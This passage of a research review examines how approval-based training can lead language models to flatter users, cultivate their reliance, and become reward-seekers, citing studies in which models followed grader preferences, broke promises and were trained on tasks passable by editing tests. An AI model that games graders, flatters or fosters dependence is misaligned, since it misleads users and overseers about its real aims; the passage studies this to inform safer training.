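Perhaps the model's least realistic assumption is that plain answers build no reliance. Oberman opens with the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right. This reliance is a side effect of good advice, and it would grow even if the system gained nothing from it.

Myopic optimization removes the incentive to cultivate in this model because it sets the discount factor to zero, so the system ignores later approval. But this result holds only if cultivation reduces immediate approval. If people like flattery immediately, as many users of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o did, flattery is a single-step reward hack and myopic training reinforces it. To prevent this, an evaluator who approves each message in advance would have to recognise the dependence the message creates and rate it lower.

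Short sessions can also help. With slower cultivation ($\eta=0.01$) and a discount factor of 0.95, the best system never cultivates reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. This result assumes that reliance returns to zero between sessions. Erasing the assistant's memory doesn't remove the person's habit of relying on it, and Oberman notes that a trusting user may begin each session with a good deal of reliance already. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose, but unless the cap is very low, the system still gains by cultivating reliance up to it. Neither measure reverses decisions the person has already made on the system's advice.

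Evidence from real use is only starting to appear. Oberman cites a 2026 analysis of real conversations by Sharma and colleagues that found measurable deference to AI systems. This finding alone doesn't show that training for approval caused the deference.

### Models that learn to pursue approval

A training rule determines which behaviour gets reinforced, but different aims can produce the same behaviour. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that notices it could cheat on a programming task by hard-coding the expected test results. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the task properly. Because the model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking, the developers get what they wanted and have nothing to penalize, yet the model would lose its reason for behaving well if the grader were removed.

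Such an aim can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that become more common in training although the reward doesn't target them. It uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of a gene. Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula has the same form, with $e^{\beta r}$ in place of reproductive success. If responses that involve thinking about the grader tend to score higher, training will make such thinking more common.

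Varied training tasks may strengthen this effect, because working out what the grader will reward helps on almost any task, while a trick for passing one kind of test helps only on that kind. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns arguments like this into quantities that developers can measure. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers checked it on several training pipelines and models.

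Højmark and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training can make a large model more reward-seeking. In their work, a late version of o3 kept or broke its promises largely according to what it believed the grader rewarded. They also ran a broader test using coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. In invented documents, the grader preferred one style, while users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law favored the opposite. The documents included opposing preferences because, in early trials, models that learned one authority's preference had assumed that the others shared it.

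Across four saved versions of the model and 14 coding tests, the model's average tendency to follow the grader's style grew as training went on. The increase was clear on some tests and small or uncertain on others. The balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to anyone it read about.

Training on flawed rewards seems to strengthen reward-seeking. Redwood Research had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks they could pass by editing the tests. The average effect of the grader's supposed preference on coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. A design that prevents reward hacking might therefore also reduce reward-seeking, though nobody has shown this.

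In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the same growth. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean that the invented documents didn't have their intended effect on it. Their evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, so it is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but weak evidence about how often it does.

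Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Apollo Research tested decoupled approval, MONA, hindsight feedback or the other designs, and these may not prevent the problem. MONA gives no credit for steering later rewards, but it still reinforces whatever an evaluator approves of at each step, and predicting the evaluator is a good way to get approval. A model that learned to pursue approval this way might influence its evaluator over many steps once deployed, even though training never rewarded that. Researchers could test for this by training copies of one model under different feedback rules, giving each copy the same contrasting documents, and then placing the copies in a task where reaching the grader takes several steps.
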